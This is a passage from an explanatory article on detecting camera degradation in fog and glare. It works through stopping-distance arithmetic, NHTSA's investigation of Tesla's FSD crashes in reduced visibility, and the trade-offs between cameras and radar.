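The error rate over all frames falls from 3.6% to 1.4%, but in fog it only falls from 15% to 10%, and the car still accepts four foggy frames in five. With a perfect score, the car would accept the 425 correct foggy frames and reject the 75 wrong ones, so the ranking is at fault as well as the threshold. Like accuracy, selective risk shows how the model performs in fog only if the developer computes it for fog separately.

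Accuracy has improved more than the ability to recognise errors. In 2023 Pau de Jorge and colleagues compared older and newer segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes by testing them on images from India and images taken in bad weather. The newer networks were much more accurate under these shifts, but their uncertainty estimates were not more reliable overall. DAFormer's apparently confident errors on road and sky in ACDC are consistent with this.

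After rejecting an answer, the system must still choose what the car does next. A medical program can pass a difficult scan to a doctor and wait, but a car on a motorway keeps moving, so it needs enough distance to slow down or for a driver to take over.

### When a warning comes too late

A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 45 m in the 1.5 seconds its driver takes to react. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m, so the car needs 120 m to stop.

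If the visibility is 100 m, an alert when a stationary car emerges from the fog is too late. By the time the driver brakes, 55 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h. A driver who has been looking elsewhere may take 3 seconds to react, which leaves 10 m for braking and leads to a collision at about 100 km/h. Automatic braking with a delay of half a second would stop the car within 90 m, but this assumes the software detects the obstacle at the full 100 m, where only 5% of its contrast is left.

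The car therefore has to slow down before it enters the fog. If its software can reliably detect a vehicle only within 50 m, the driver can stop in time from at most 17 m/s, or about 62 km/h. Slowing from 30 to 17 m/s takes about 96 m, including the reaction time, so the system would have to recognise the fog bank from roughly 100 m outside it, while the road immediately ahead is still clear. A detector that only measures how badly the current view has deteriorated would give its warning after the car had entered the fog.

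False alarms make early warnings difficult. A detector that checks the view once a second and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks in clear conditions would interrupt the driver about every three hours, and drivers may learn to ignore it. Waiting for two seconds of consistent evidence would remove many false alarms, but a car moving at 30 m/s travels 60 m in that time.

### The investigation of Tesla

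Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises it. It perceives the road through cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and, as part of the change, introduced software to detect degraded visibility. NHTSA has been investigating since 2024 whether Tesla's warnings come too late or not at all.

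NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.41 million Tesla vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. In its first letter to Tesla, NHTSA noted that the drivers may not have known they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. Waymo decides where and when its cars may drive themselves, but with FSD much of that decision falls to the driver.

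On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

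In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This resembles the hidden car in the fog, although the documents do not show whether the cameras recorded too little to detect the vehicle or the software missed it.

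The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Based on its analysis, Tesla said the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it might have affected the other six. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was also concerned about the updated system.

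Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### What the agency has asked for

A 15-page letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for much of the evidence that a test of degradation detection would need:

- the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
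- the time from the moment an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages;
- the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detection software, with their thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training data;
- changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any effect on missed detections.

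The distances would be useful to compare with the 120 m needed to stop. If FSD detects a stopped car at 150 m in clear air but only at 60 m in fog, it has to warn the driver about the fog, because at 30 m/s a warning about the car would come too late. The question about unnecessary braking concerns the usual trade-off in setting a threshold, since a change that suppresses false alarms can also suppress true ones.

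The letter's definition of reduced visibility covers only circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, and the letter notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may clear darkness. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has acknowledged that the company's cameras have trouble identifying small animals on dark roads, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

NHTSA also asks how Tesla warns its drivers. In 2024 the company changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asks for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. A driver who has to notice a silent yellow message may need more than 1.5 seconds. NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another,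 Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Glare can also weaken driver monitoring. FSD mainly uses a cabin camera to check whether drivers are paying attention. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), Tesla's manual says that this monitoring will not activate when the driver wears sunglasses. A low sun can therefore impair the view of the road while giving drivers a reason to wear sunglasses, which leaves the car to rely on other checks of their attention.

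Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. Those eight included the answers about individual crashes and software changes, but not the one about detection distances. By early December, no reply from Tesla had become public, and there was no sign of a recall or of the case closing. Tesla may have replied in confidence, which NHTSA's procedures allow companies to request. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which would mean by about September 2027.

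NHTSA alleges that the system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The public documents do not show that the agency has established this defect. Nine crashes do not give a crash rate without mileage, which the agency has requested by month and driving mode but not by visibility. A low rate would not by itself rule out the defect, because attentive drivers may have prevented crashes that the system did not warn them about.

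### Cameras alone

In an April 2025 earnings call, according to NHTSA's summary, Tesla said that a breakthrough it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The phrase presumably means that the network uses raw sensor values instead of a processed picture. This could help, because an ordinary picture has 256 brightness levels per colour, while a 12-bit sensor has 4,096. A pedestrian who differs from a bright background by 2% of the full brightness range would differ by about 5 levels in the picture and about 80 in the raw values.

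Raw values cannot restore detail in saturated pixels or remove scattered light, and they help little in dense fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's test results on the feature and its assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

Tesla's more general defence is Musk's claim in December, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026), that supervised FSD is seven times safer than purely manual driving. Even if that figure is right, it is an average, so the system could still perform poorly in fog. Drivers also choose when to use FSD and intervene when it errs, so the figure measures the driver and the software together.

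Musk argues that radar adds more noise than information. In messages to Electrek's editor, quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he said cameras had become so good that ordinary radar made the car less safe. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which openly criticises Tesla's approach, replies that high-resolution radar is now common.

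Suppose a camera misses 10% of stopped cars in fog, a radar misses 5%, and their errors are independent. A vehicle that brakes when either one detects something would miss only 0.5%. But if the camera raises a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches of road and the radar on 2%, the vehicle would brake needlessly on about 3%. Musk's argument is strongest for old, coarse radars, which can mistake a bridge or a metal sign for an obstacle. Radars with better resolution make fewer of these mistakes, and software can also give the radar more weight when the camera's view is poor.

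A second sensor also helps detect degradation. If radar detects a vehicle 90 m ahead where the camera shows only pale road, the disagreement is evidence that the camera is failing, even if the model was never trained on that kind of fog. Lidar can provide the same check in darkness and most glare, but it is weaker in fog.

Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek, which has not seen the document, infers that it almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but the title is poor evidence of what the analysis found.

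People also drive by sight, and careful drivers slow down in fog. A camera-only car could do the same, but it might have to drive more slowly or hand over control more often than a car with radar. It would also have to recognise poor visibility reliably, because it has no second sensor to detect what the cameras miss.
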